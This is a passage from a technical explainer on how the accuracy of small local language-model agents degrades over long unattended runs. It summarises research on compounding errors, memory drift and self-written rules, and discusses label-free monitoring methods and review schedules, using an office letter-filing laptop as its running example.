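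All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect run by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed above 50% for more turns than smaller ones. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right whenever the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

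### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline may occur because longer contexts are harder to use, or because the model imitates mistakes in its own earlier answers. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, but the loss was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with over 200 billion parameters. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Even the largest models they tested were vulnerable to it. This is probably because models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, and a text full of wrong sums is most plausibly followed by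 another wrong sum. Gumaan's very small models behaved similarly when a failed attempt stayed in the prompt.

Written reasoning did stop earlier mistakes from reducing accuracy in this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and the software removed reasoning from previous turns from the context. Telling models to recheck the total at each turn worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

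Adding numbers is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents, which are models that act through software tools. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept repeating a search that had already failed. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in a run was the first mistake.

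### Longer chains with small models

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, including three with 1.2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on chains of tool calls. The agent had to follow each chain to its end, but each call revealed only the next link, so it couldn't plan ahead. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for five of the models.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
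|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |

Individual table cells are unreliable because each percentage appears to come from about 15 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, succeeded more often with 16 links than with 4, which a constant error rate could not produce. The overall pattern is clearer, as both models with 7 to 8 billion parameters succeeded in every run with two links but in fewer than one in seven with eight.

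Mittal also projects success rates for longer work from an average reliability of 61% per step, such as 42% for 8 steps. But if each step independently had a 61% chance of success, all 8 would succeed only about 2% of the time ($0.61^8$). Averaging over tasks of very different difficulty might give 42%, so the projections are a poor guide to any particular system.

In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which agrees with Sinha and colleagues' findings. The two studies disagree about deleting old context. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. In three of Mittal's tasks, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history, but by half with a shortened one. The results probably differ because the tasks need different information for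 the next step. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the running total depends only on the previous total and the word list, so older turns add only noise and mistakes. Mittal suggests that shortening the history removed the model's own working, which it still needed.

The model can file each letter without information from the previous one, so the program should start every letter with a fresh context containing only the instructions, the folder list and the letter. Ordinary code, not the model, should do any adding up. If the owner wants to show the model earlier filings as examples, they should use only filings that a person has checked.

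### Simulated weeks

An agent that runs for weeks also has to act at the right times. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying real news, market prices and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards on a simulated clock. The eight tasks lasted between two weeks and two months. Some were routine, such as sending a daily digest of popular posts, while others required judgement, such as warning that a prediction market was about to move.

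All eight models run on their providers' servers, so none of the results comes from a small local model. Each agent could wake up in one of three ways. It could choose how long to sleep after each action, write a program that watched for events and woke it, or run on a fixed schedule to which it could add times. The table shows the average percentage of work completed correctly and on time in the four routine tasks, calculated from the published figures for all eight models.

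| Task | Length | Own choice of sleep | Own watching program | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a digest every day | 30 days | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Report three prices every hour | 14 days | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Enter company filings in a web form | 2 months | 28 | 50 | 55 |
| Meet deadlines on a broker's website | 14 days | 54 | 47 | 63 |

Fixed schedules did better than self-chosen sleep on all four averages, including those for the last two tasks, which required a web browser. Agents that chose their own sleep times sometimes skipped whole days of browser work. On the broker's website, however, four of the eight models did worse on a schedule, partly because some of those runs reached their spending limit before the end. The researchers also set the schedule's minimum frequency and didn't let the agent reduce it, so part of the benefit came from a person's choice of timing.

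Waking a system more often can make its answers worse, because it has more chances to spoil an answer it had already finished. When agents had to maintain forecasts for a month, those that woke on a schedule did so most often and kept pushing their probabilities towards 0 or 100%, which produced many confident wrong forecasts.

The individual failures are more worrying than the averages. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its daily digest correctly for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing ones on the last day, even though the software had kept the original instruction in its context throughout. In another task, agents chose a sleep interval at the start and hardly changed it, even when it was bad. One Qwen3.7-plus run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38.

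Jin and colleagues also compared the five strongest models for each task. In every task, scores varied more between repeated runs with the same model and the same way of waking than between models. On the web-form task, the standard deviation across runs of the same set-up was 22 points. A successful trial week is therefore weak evidence that the next run will go equally well.

For the laptop, the operating system can start the filing program at nine every morning, so the model never has to decide when to work. The owner can also replace some of the model's routine steps with ordinary code. In the price task, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 99.8% when it wrote a program that fetched and reported the prices, but only 37% when it did the job itself on a schedule. But a bad program fails just as consistently. DeepSeek-V4-flash averaged 55% using its own programs, with a standard deviation of 51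 points. The owner should therefore write or test the code before leaving.

### Memory that goes out of date

Filing each letter from scratch loses some useful information, such as the owner's remark that letters from one insurer concern the car and not the house. A memory file can keep it, but the file brings its own problems. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, divide them into four kinds:

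- **Compression:** a shortened note drops a detail that later turns out to matter, such as an exception for one supplier.
- **Interference:** similar entries pile up, and the system picks the amount that belongs to another supplier with nearly the same name.
- **Revision:** a fact changes, but the system goes on using the old one or a figure calculated from it.
- **Maintenance:** an update or a change of model makes the system lose facts it had stored.

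Zhu and colleagues ran six models with ten memory systems for 50 to 200 sessions, or 10 to 40 weeks at one session per working day. Accuracy generally fell over time, at a rate that depended on the memory system. Answers remained well written even after the memory had lost the value they should have included. Questions about calculated facts, such as how often a value had changed, became much harder as updates accumulated, even when the model had the full history in its context. Replacing the model damaged memories that the model had to maintain by rewriting them, but barely affected systems that searched stored records.

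Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* They wrote long conversations in which facts and decisions changed, then asked questions that each had one tempting wrong answer, usually an outdated value. With the whole conversation in its context, the model answered 15% of the questions correctly and gave the tempting answer to 65%. The shorter conversations had only about 3,000 tokens, so length alone can't explain the failure. The questions were deliberately difficult and the model answered without written reasoning, so an ordinary office would see fewer such mistakes.

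Fan and colleagues then added a memory that marked old facts as replaced. Qwen's accuracy rose to 23%, but it still gave the tempting answer 64% of the time. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved much more, from 15% to 36%. A simpler method worked better on a smaller set of 60 questions. Before answering, the model listed every value the relevant fact had held, in order, and then applied fixed rules, such as letting later values replace earlier ones. This added 32 to 67 points across both models and six ways of storing or searching the conversation. A control prompt with the same source text and word limit scored 15 to 32 points lower than this method, so that much of the gain came from the list and the rules themselves.

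Storing each fact with its date in a table on the laptop can avoid much of the problem. If a supplier changes its payment terms from 30 days to 14, a program can look up the latest entry, so the model doesn't have to choose between the old and new terms.

Stored notes can also influence unrelated jobs. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, none of them small, on professional tasks while giving them irrelevant notes about the user's private life. In one scenario, a note that the user skimmed novels made the agent more likely to choose a quick check over a thorough one before merging product catalogues. These notes worsened 38 to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral notes. The researchers had selected the scenarios to produce the largest effect, so these figures are worst cases. The results still support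 giving the model only the notes that concern the sender of the current letter.

### Rules the system writes for itself

Some agents also try to learn from experience by writing down a general rule after finishing a task and reading it before later tasks. Suppose the laptop has filed the payment reminder under Advertising because the letter offered a discount for prompt payment. It might then write a rule that letters offering discounts are advertising, and it would file the next five reminders there too. If the owner deletes the rule but leaves those filings in the record, the laptop can look at the six discount letters under Advertising and write the same rule again.

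Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. To test whether storing guidance does harm, they compared two versions of an agent that kept records of past tasks and could write guidance before a new one. One version stored the guidance for later use, while the other discarded it after each task. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then faced separate test tasks with its memory frozen.

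The table compares the percentage of test tasks the models completed with memory and without it. The household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it on the table, are simulated in text. In the shopping tasks, the agent has to buy a product that matches a description.

| Model and task | No memory | Rules stored | Rules discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
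| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the rules worked better than storing them in all four cases. The loss from storing them ranged from 3.3 points to 28, the largest being the drop from 54.7% to 26.7%. Qwen still did much better with stored rules than with no memory, but for Llama the stored rules cancelled out nearly all the benefit of experience. None of the study's three models is small, and the third has 31 billion parameters.

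The evidence that errors lead to further errors is weaker than the evidence that storing rules does harm. Wang and colleagues found that, in most of the six settings they examined, rules written from records made under a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, but they note that this doesn't prove causation. In a separate test on 30 tasks, they gave Qwen prepared rules. It completed 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with good ones and 20% with bad ones, so it completed one fewer task with bad rules than with none.

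All these agents got feedback on whether each practice task had succeeded, and used it to pick successful runs as examples and to learn what to avoid from failed ones. The laptop gets no such feedback on its filing until the owner comes back, so it would have to treat a misfiled reminder as an example to follow. The safer design keeps the letters and the filing log but learns nothing from them until the owner has corrected the errors.

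Letting an agent rewrite its own program carries the same risk. Jin and colleagues had a model revise the market-warning agent's software every three days, using the actual outcomes up to that point. Revisions by a stronger model raised the average score from 11.2 to 13.3, though the results varied widely. When the agent's own model, GPT-5.6 luna, made the revisions, the score fell to 7.3. Its revisions had replaced judgement with brittle rules, including a list of 47 title patterns copied from past headlines.

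### Using idle time

The laptop is idle for most of the day. At 25 tokens a second, it could write 900,000 tokens in ten hours overnight. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model can use such time to work through a text before anyone asks about it. On two sets of adapted maths problems, this preparation cut the computation needed at question time to about a fifth for the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set and 18% on the other. When several questions concerned the same text, the average computation per question fell by a factor of 2.5.

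The benefit was greatest when the questions were easy to predict. In an office, someone will probably ask when a bill is due and how much it is for, so the laptop can extract both overnight, repeating the extraction ten times to see whether the answers agree. It can also use ordinary programs to run the slower checks. But preparation adds no new information, and one error can affect several answers. If the model misreads the due date at night, every answer based on that date will be wrong the next day.

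Some systems use idle time to merge their stored notes into fewer, shorter ones. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that repeated summarising can gradually distort facts. Their argument is conceptual, but a simple calculation shows how losses could compound. If each nightly rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has only a 55% chance of surviving 30 nights. If the laptop instead writes a new summary from the original letters every night, the detail still has a 98% chance of appearing in the thirtieth summary.

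Deleting old notes by age doesn't reliably remove the wrong ones. Lam and colleagues describe a formula that gives each note a weight based on the time $\Delta\tau$ since the system last used it:

$$w = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how long notes last and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. With $\eta = 30$ days and $\kappa = 1$, a note that has gone unused for 30 days has a weight of 0.37, and the system might delete it. A note used yesterday has a weight of 0.97. The system would retrieve the false rule about discounts whenever a reminder arrived, so that rule would keep a high weight, while a correct note about an annual tax letter would lose weight. The date the owner last confirmed a note would be a better guide.

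### Training on majority answers

A system could also update the model's parameters between visits. Without an answer key, it can sample many answers to each question, treat the most common one as correct and train the model to give it more often. This can raise accuracy, because the most common answer is often right when a single answer is wrong.

Suppose the model sorts ten kinds of letter into folders. For eight kinds, it chooses the right folder 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes over several others. For the other two, it chooses the right folder 30% of the time and one particular wrong folder 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 54%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 80%, but it now misfiles the last two kinds every time. Asking it about the same letter ten times would sometimes have exposed these mistakes before training, but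 no longer does, because all ten answers agree.

In Bahuguna's test, voting made a right answer less likely on most of the hard science questions. Training could do better than voting if improvement on some questions carried over to others, but mistakes could carry over too.

Training can also collapse, because the reward depends only on agreement. A model that put every letter in Bills would agree with itself perfectly and earn the highest reward. Repeating the training is also risky. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained repeatedly on their own output reproduced the original data less and less faithfully.

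The owner would also have to retest the threshold after any such update, so the laptop should keep the model's parameters fixed while the owner is away. The owner can use the corrected filings as training data afterwards.

### Replaying a month before leaving

Tests of small models over weeks of real use seem to be rare. The closest example here is *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), which studies a home-automation system in everyday use and compares models separately for each kind of request. Smaller models could take over requests that made up 28% of the spending on hosted models, with no loss in task success, and the larger model wasn't always the best one for a request. When a request operated a device, poor calibration caused more trouble than poor accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether the models' quality changes over time.

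The owner can get closer to an answer by copying the method of Jin and colleagues. Four weeks of old post at forty letters a day is 800 letters, which the laptop can process in 80 minutes at six seconds each. The program should process them in date order, with the clock set to match, and keep whatever memory it will keep during the real absence.

Comparing the first week with the last reveals only large changes. With 200 letters a week and an error rate of about 10%, a difference of up to 6 percentage points could easily be chance. A second replay with the memory switched off can reveal smaller differences, because the model files the same letters both times. If the version with memory makes more mistakes in the fourth week, the owner should leave the memory off. If the model samples its answers instead of using greedy decoding, each version needs several replays, because runs with the same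 setup can give different results.

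## How can a system notice falling quality without correct answers?

A system can detect changes in its inputs, confidence or software, but none of these proves that more of its answers are wrong. Any estimate of accuracy from unmarked output depends on an assumption about how the work has changed, and some changes can't be detected from anything on the laptop. To catch those, a person has to mark a small random sample of the filings. Checks that don't use correct answers are still useful, because they can show that the sample is needed sooner.

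### The same letters with different answers

Suppose the laptop files 200 letters a week and gets 180 right. Twenty of the 180 are car insurance renewals, which it puts in Insurance with a confidence of 0.95. In the fourth week, the accountant decides that everything about the car belongs in the Car folder. The renewals look the same as before, and the model still puts them in Insurance with the same confidence, so its accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. As with the new stamp price, a program that reads only the letters and the model's output can't detect the drop.

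Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knew everything about the old letters and their answers, and everything about the new letters except their answers, would still have to assume something about the change to work out the new accuracy. The assumption must be strong enough to determine how the right answers now depend on the letters.

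Two reasonable assumptions can give different results. Suppose half of the marked letters are bills and half are advertising. A discount appears in 90% of the advertising and 20% of the bills. The model files every letter with a discount under Advertising and the rest under Bills, and it is right 85% of the time. Later, the share of letters with a discount rises from 55% to 76%.

If the office is getting more advertising but each kind of letter is written as before, then 80% of the post is now advertising and accuracy has risen to 88%. Researchers call this label shift. If instead a letter with a discount is as likely to be advertising as before, accuracy has fallen to about 84%, and the change is called covariate shift. The unmarked letters are the same in both cases, so the office can't tell from them alone whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

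### Comparing new letters with old ones

The simplest monitors use only the inputs. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes the usual design, in which a program measures how much a recent window of inputs differs from a reference sample, updates the measurement as inputs arrive, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. The laptop could track the letters' length, language, or how many come from new senders. If 2% normally come from new senders, a week of 200 letters should contain about four. An alarm set at ten or more would sound falsely in fewer than 1% of weeks.

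The post can change without causing more mistakes, and a new electricity company with tidy bills might even raise accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that input changes gave an early warning for a model that reads medical images, but didn't always come with worse performance.

If the owner has measured accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar letters, the laptop can estimate the week's overall accuracy by averaging the two figures, weighted by each kind's share of the post. This assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of letters changes but the correct answer for any given letter does not. The estimate would therefore miss the effect of the accountant's new rule, which changed the accuracy for a familiar kind of letter.

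The text may also not show what has changed. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that shifts can involve things a human reader would notice but a language model can't capture from the text. For example, the colleague may know that a supplier has become the office's landlord, so its letters are now about rent.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

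Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). On marked data, the program sets a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the share that are correct. On new data, it uses the share of answers above that threshold as its accuracy estimate. In the ten invented filings, seven were right and seven had a varied signal above 0.65, so the threshold is 0.65. If only 120 of the next 200 letters are above it, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The flat signal is 0.70 for every letter, so ATC can only estimate 0% or 100% from it.

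The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. For any threshold $t$,

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{share above } t = P(\text{right, not above } t) - P(\text{wrong, above } t)$$

In the ten filings, ATC counts the misfiled payment reminder as correct because it is above the threshold, and the correctly filed warranty card as wrong because it is below, so the two errors cancel. ATC works on new data as long as such errors keep cancelling. The accountant's rule adds 20 wrong answers above the threshold and nothing below it, so the estimate stays at 90% while accuracy falls to 80%.

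Garg and colleagues tested ATC mainly on image classifiers. On most datasets, its estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. Errors were much larger when a familiar category included new kinds of things, such as animal species missing from the training data. In one set of these tests, the best version of ATC was off by about 7 to 18 points. Bills from unfamiliar suppliers would be a similar change for the laptop. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each predicted category, which here would be each folder.

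Agreement between models may also signal accuracy, but it can mislead in the same way. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can increase even when the predictions are consistently wrong. It recommends adding an outside source of knowledge, such as the large general-purpose model it uses.

### Tests on language models

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested such estimates on nine language models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, using ten sets of maths and science questions. A program recorded how token entropy varied in each answer, and a small classifier trained on one to four of the sets used these records to estimate accuracy on the others. ATC, using only the highest entropy in each answer, did at least as well overall, with estimates typically off by about 8 points.

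An error of 8 points could hide most of a fall from 90% to 80%. But these estimates had to carry over from one set of questions to another, and the laptop's post may change less than those sets differed, so the error there may be smaller.

The choice of marked examples mattered more than the classifier's design. The typical error was 20 to 27 points with one training set, depending on the model, and 6 to 16 points with four. Training sets that were all easy or all hard worked worst, so here too the owner should include letters the model gets wrong.

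The accuracy of these estimates was only weakly related to AUROC. A signal too noisy to identify individual errors can still give a good average, because the noise cancels out over many answers. A signal that works poorly for choosing which letters to hold back may therefore still be worth recording as a weekly average.

The results were less consistent for open-ended conversations, where another language model scored the answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro divided the conversations into 11 categories and checked whether entropy could predict the average score of each. The correlation was 0.91 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.22 for Qwen3-4B and −0.22 for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral. Only four of the nine models had a clear positive correlation, and a good result in maths and science didn't guarantee one in conversations. The owner would have to test the method on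 the laptop's model and summaries, and retrain the classifier after changing the prompt or the temperature.

### Alarms that allow for repeated checks

If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten weeks is 40%. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the program checks.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, built a test that monitors a model's errors as new cases arrive, without new labels. They train a second model to predict the first one's errors, then use labelled data to choose a cutoff for those predictions above which most cases really are errors. The test tracks the share of new cases above the cutoff and subtracts the share of false flags found in the labelled data. It raises an alarm when the remainder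 has risen by more than chance would explain.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the share of correct cases above the cutoff doesn't grow. A supplier's new layout could break this condition by making many correctly filed bills look doubtful. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed declines, and the test raises no alarm if wrong answers look like right ones, as they do under the accountant's rule.

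Amoukou and colleagues tried the method on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each model learned from one US state's data for 2014, then made predictions for other states and years. The test caught 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average the alarm came about 430 records after the change, which would be just over two weeks of the laptop's post.

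*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. A small classifier turns the model's confidence signals into a probability that each answer is right, and a statistical test compares the average probability on new data with the average on marked data. The filter returns "suitable" only if the test rules out an unacceptable fall, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This is a good default for an unattended system, because the filter won't return "suitable" when it has too little data.

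In nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy was more than 3 points lower than on the test data. These trials used image classifiers, though, and the study's one text dataset contained no change of source or period.

The filter, too, addresses only covariate shift, and Pouget and colleagues show that it can't guarantee a low rate of wrong approvals if the estimated probabilities are badly calibrated on the new data. They suggest collecting a small marked sample from time to time and correcting the margin:

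$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

Here $m$ is the acceptable fall in accuracy, and each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Suppose the owner accepts a fall of 5 points, and the classifier overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the old letters and by 4 on the new ones. If the estimated accuracy falls by more than 2 points, the true accuracy has then fallen by more than 5.

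### Adaptive methods need answers too

Some systems adjust themselves as the work changes. Conformal methods return a set of possible answers, such as Bills and Banking, and aim to include the right one a chosen share of the time. In the adaptive version that El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study, the program changes the size of the sets after each result:

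$$\alpha_{\text{next}} = \alpha_{\text{now}} + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err})$$

The target share of misses is $\alpha$, the step size is $\gamma$, and $\text{err}$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. A lower $\alpha_{\text{now}}$ gives larger sets. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_{\text{now}}$ from 0.100 to 0.091 and a hit raises it from 0.100 to 0.101, so nine hits cancel one miss.

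The program can't compute $\text{err}$ while the owner is away, because it has no correct answers. If it counted every letter without a complaint as a hit, the working value would rise from 0.10 to 0.19 after 90 letters, and the sets would shrink even if the model was making more mistakes. The program should leave the value unchanged until it has answers.

Correct answers that arrive late are still usable, but they make the system slower to adjust. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that the system can also overshoot, because it makes several more predictions before it receives feedback on its last correction. The paper's remedy is to make smaller corrections.

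People may also lack time to follow up every prediction. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, choose at random which ones to follow up and weight each result to make up for the rest. If the owner follows up one letter in four, each error found counts as four.

Some answers arrive late, by post. A payment reminder suggests that someone missed a bill, so the program can check where it filed the original. But bills paid on time produce no reminder, so these answers come mostly from mistakes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that late labels can keep a monitor's guarantee valid, provided the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Reminders don't meet this condition, so the laptop can treat a rise in them as a warning but shouldn't calculate an error rate from them.

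### Stored test questions

The owner can also leave the laptop 50 letters with known answers. Suppose the model normally gets 90% right and the alarm sounds at nine or more errors. For an error rate $e$, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{k=9}^{50}\binom{50}{k}e^k(1-e)^{50-k}$$

The chance of an alarm is about 6% when accuracy is still 90% and about 69% when it has fallen to 80%, so almost a third of such falls would go unnoticed.

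These figures assume a fresh random draw of letters for each test. If the laptop reuses the same 50 letters and nothing in the system changes, an ideal model with greedy decoding gives the same 50 answers every night. The number of errors then can't vary by chance, and repeating the test adds no information about accuracy.

Real systems aren't perfectly repeatable. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions with the same command and no random sampling. Between the runs, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. With different software or hardware, up to 2.8% changed, although in theory neither should affect the answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. Overall accuracy changed no more than would be expected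 by chance. At these rates, about one letter in 50 on the laptop would switch between right and wrong.

The program should therefore compare the results letter by letter. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every question whose result stayed the same. If a change to the system is harmless, each remaining question is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Five new errors with no improvements would happen by chance once in 32 times ($0.5^5$), which is good evidence of a decline, while five new errors with five improvements would be no evidence of one. With their full set of questions, this test could detect a loss of 0.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B after a change in how the software stored its working data.

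Letters that the model always gets right add little to such a test. Kübler and colleagues ran the model ten times with a little randomness on 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 never changed between right and wrong. The remaining questions still included 86% of the changes caused by compressing the model to 4 bits. When choosing the 50 stored letters, the owner can similarly favour those that the model sometimes misfiles. Accuracy on them will be lower than on ordinary post, so the score is suitable only for comparisons.

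The laptop can run all 50 in about five minutes a night, with the same prompt and memory file it uses for real letters. This would catch a bad software update, an accidental edit to the prompt, or memory notes that have begun to mislead the model. It would miss the accountant's new rule, because the stored answer for a car insurance renewal is still Insurance and the test would keep marking that outdated filing as right.

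### A random sample for a person to mark

To detect changes in the world, someone has to compare recent filings with the folders that are correct now. If that person checks 50 filings chosen at random, the 6% and 69% above do apply, because each check uses a new sample. A fall to 70% would trigger the alarm 98% of the time.

The sample has to come from all the letters that the laptop filed, however confident the model was. The owner will look at the held letters anyway, but those are the doubtful ones, so their error rate is a poor guide to the rest. Checking only the least confident filings would also miss the car insurance renewals, which the model files with a confidence of 0.95.

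A second model can make the sample go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model mark the remaining answers and use the human marks to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{error rate} = \text{judge's rate on unmarked letters} + (\text{true rate} - \text{judge's rate})\text{ on marked letters}$$

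Suppose the judge finds errors in 5% of 300 filings that no person has marked. In another 50 filings, which a person has marked, the judge finds errors in 4% and the person in 12%. Adding this 8-point gap to the 5% gives an estimated error rate of 13%. A bad judge doesn't bias the estimate, because the gap corrects for the judge's mistakes, but a bad judge also does little to reduce the estimate's random error.

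Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with one marked and fifteen unmarked answers at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. With human marks alone, the alarm came at about step 530. It came at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter judge added, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1 instead. The smaller judge, which would fit on the laptop, therefore saved only about 20 of the 250 marked answers otherwise needed to raise the alarm after the limit was passed.

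If the colleague marked five letters a day, 250 would take ten working weeks. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole run, because a long good period hides a recent decline. Separate batches of 50 detect a sudden fall sooner, but each has a 6% chance of a false alarm. In a related test on images, a monitor with no human marks never raised an alarm during the run, although the error rate had passed the limit.

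### How often to review

A longer gap between reviews saves marking time but lets errors build up. Suppose a review takes $R$ minutes, a serious decline begins on a share $\lambda$ of working days, and each day of undetected decline wastes $\ell$ minutes. With $T$ working days between reviews, a decline lasts $T/2$ days on average before the next one. If reviews always catch it and declines are rare, the average cost per day is

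$$\frac{R}{T} + \frac{\lambda \ell T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{\lambda \ell}}$$

If the laptop holds back 30% of its forty letters a day, it files 28. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 30% then adds 5.6 errors a day, which is 56 minutes lost if each error takes ten minutes. Marking 50 letters takes about 50 minutes. If one such decline happens every 100 working days, the best interval between checks is about 13 working days. The table shows how this interval changes with volume and the time lost per error.

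| Letters filed per day | Minutes lost per error | Extra minutes lost per day of decline | Working days between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 27 |
| 28 | 10 | 56 | 13 |
| 112 | 10 | 224 | 7 |
| 28 | 50 | 280 | 6 |

The interval between reviews halves if there are four times as many letters, or if each error is four times as expensive. The owner can only guess how often quality declines, but the square root limits the damage from a bad guess. If declines are four times as common as the owner thinks, the right interval is half as long. Declines are most likely just after someone has installed or changed the system, so the first review should come as soon as there are 50 filings to sample, which takes two days in this example.

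The average also does not account for deadlines. A bill payable within 14 days can fall due before a review that comes after 13 working days, so somebody should check every week for filings that could contain a missed bill, even if the rest can wait.

Based on these figures, the system doesn't need a full review during the owner's one-week absence, provided it has already passed its first one. If the nightly test or the count of new senders raises an alarm during the week, the laptop should stop filing and hold every letter until someone has marked a sample. The colleague should also be able to tell the program about a new rule. For example, one line from the accountant about car insurance would prevent errors that none of the label-free monitors could detect.
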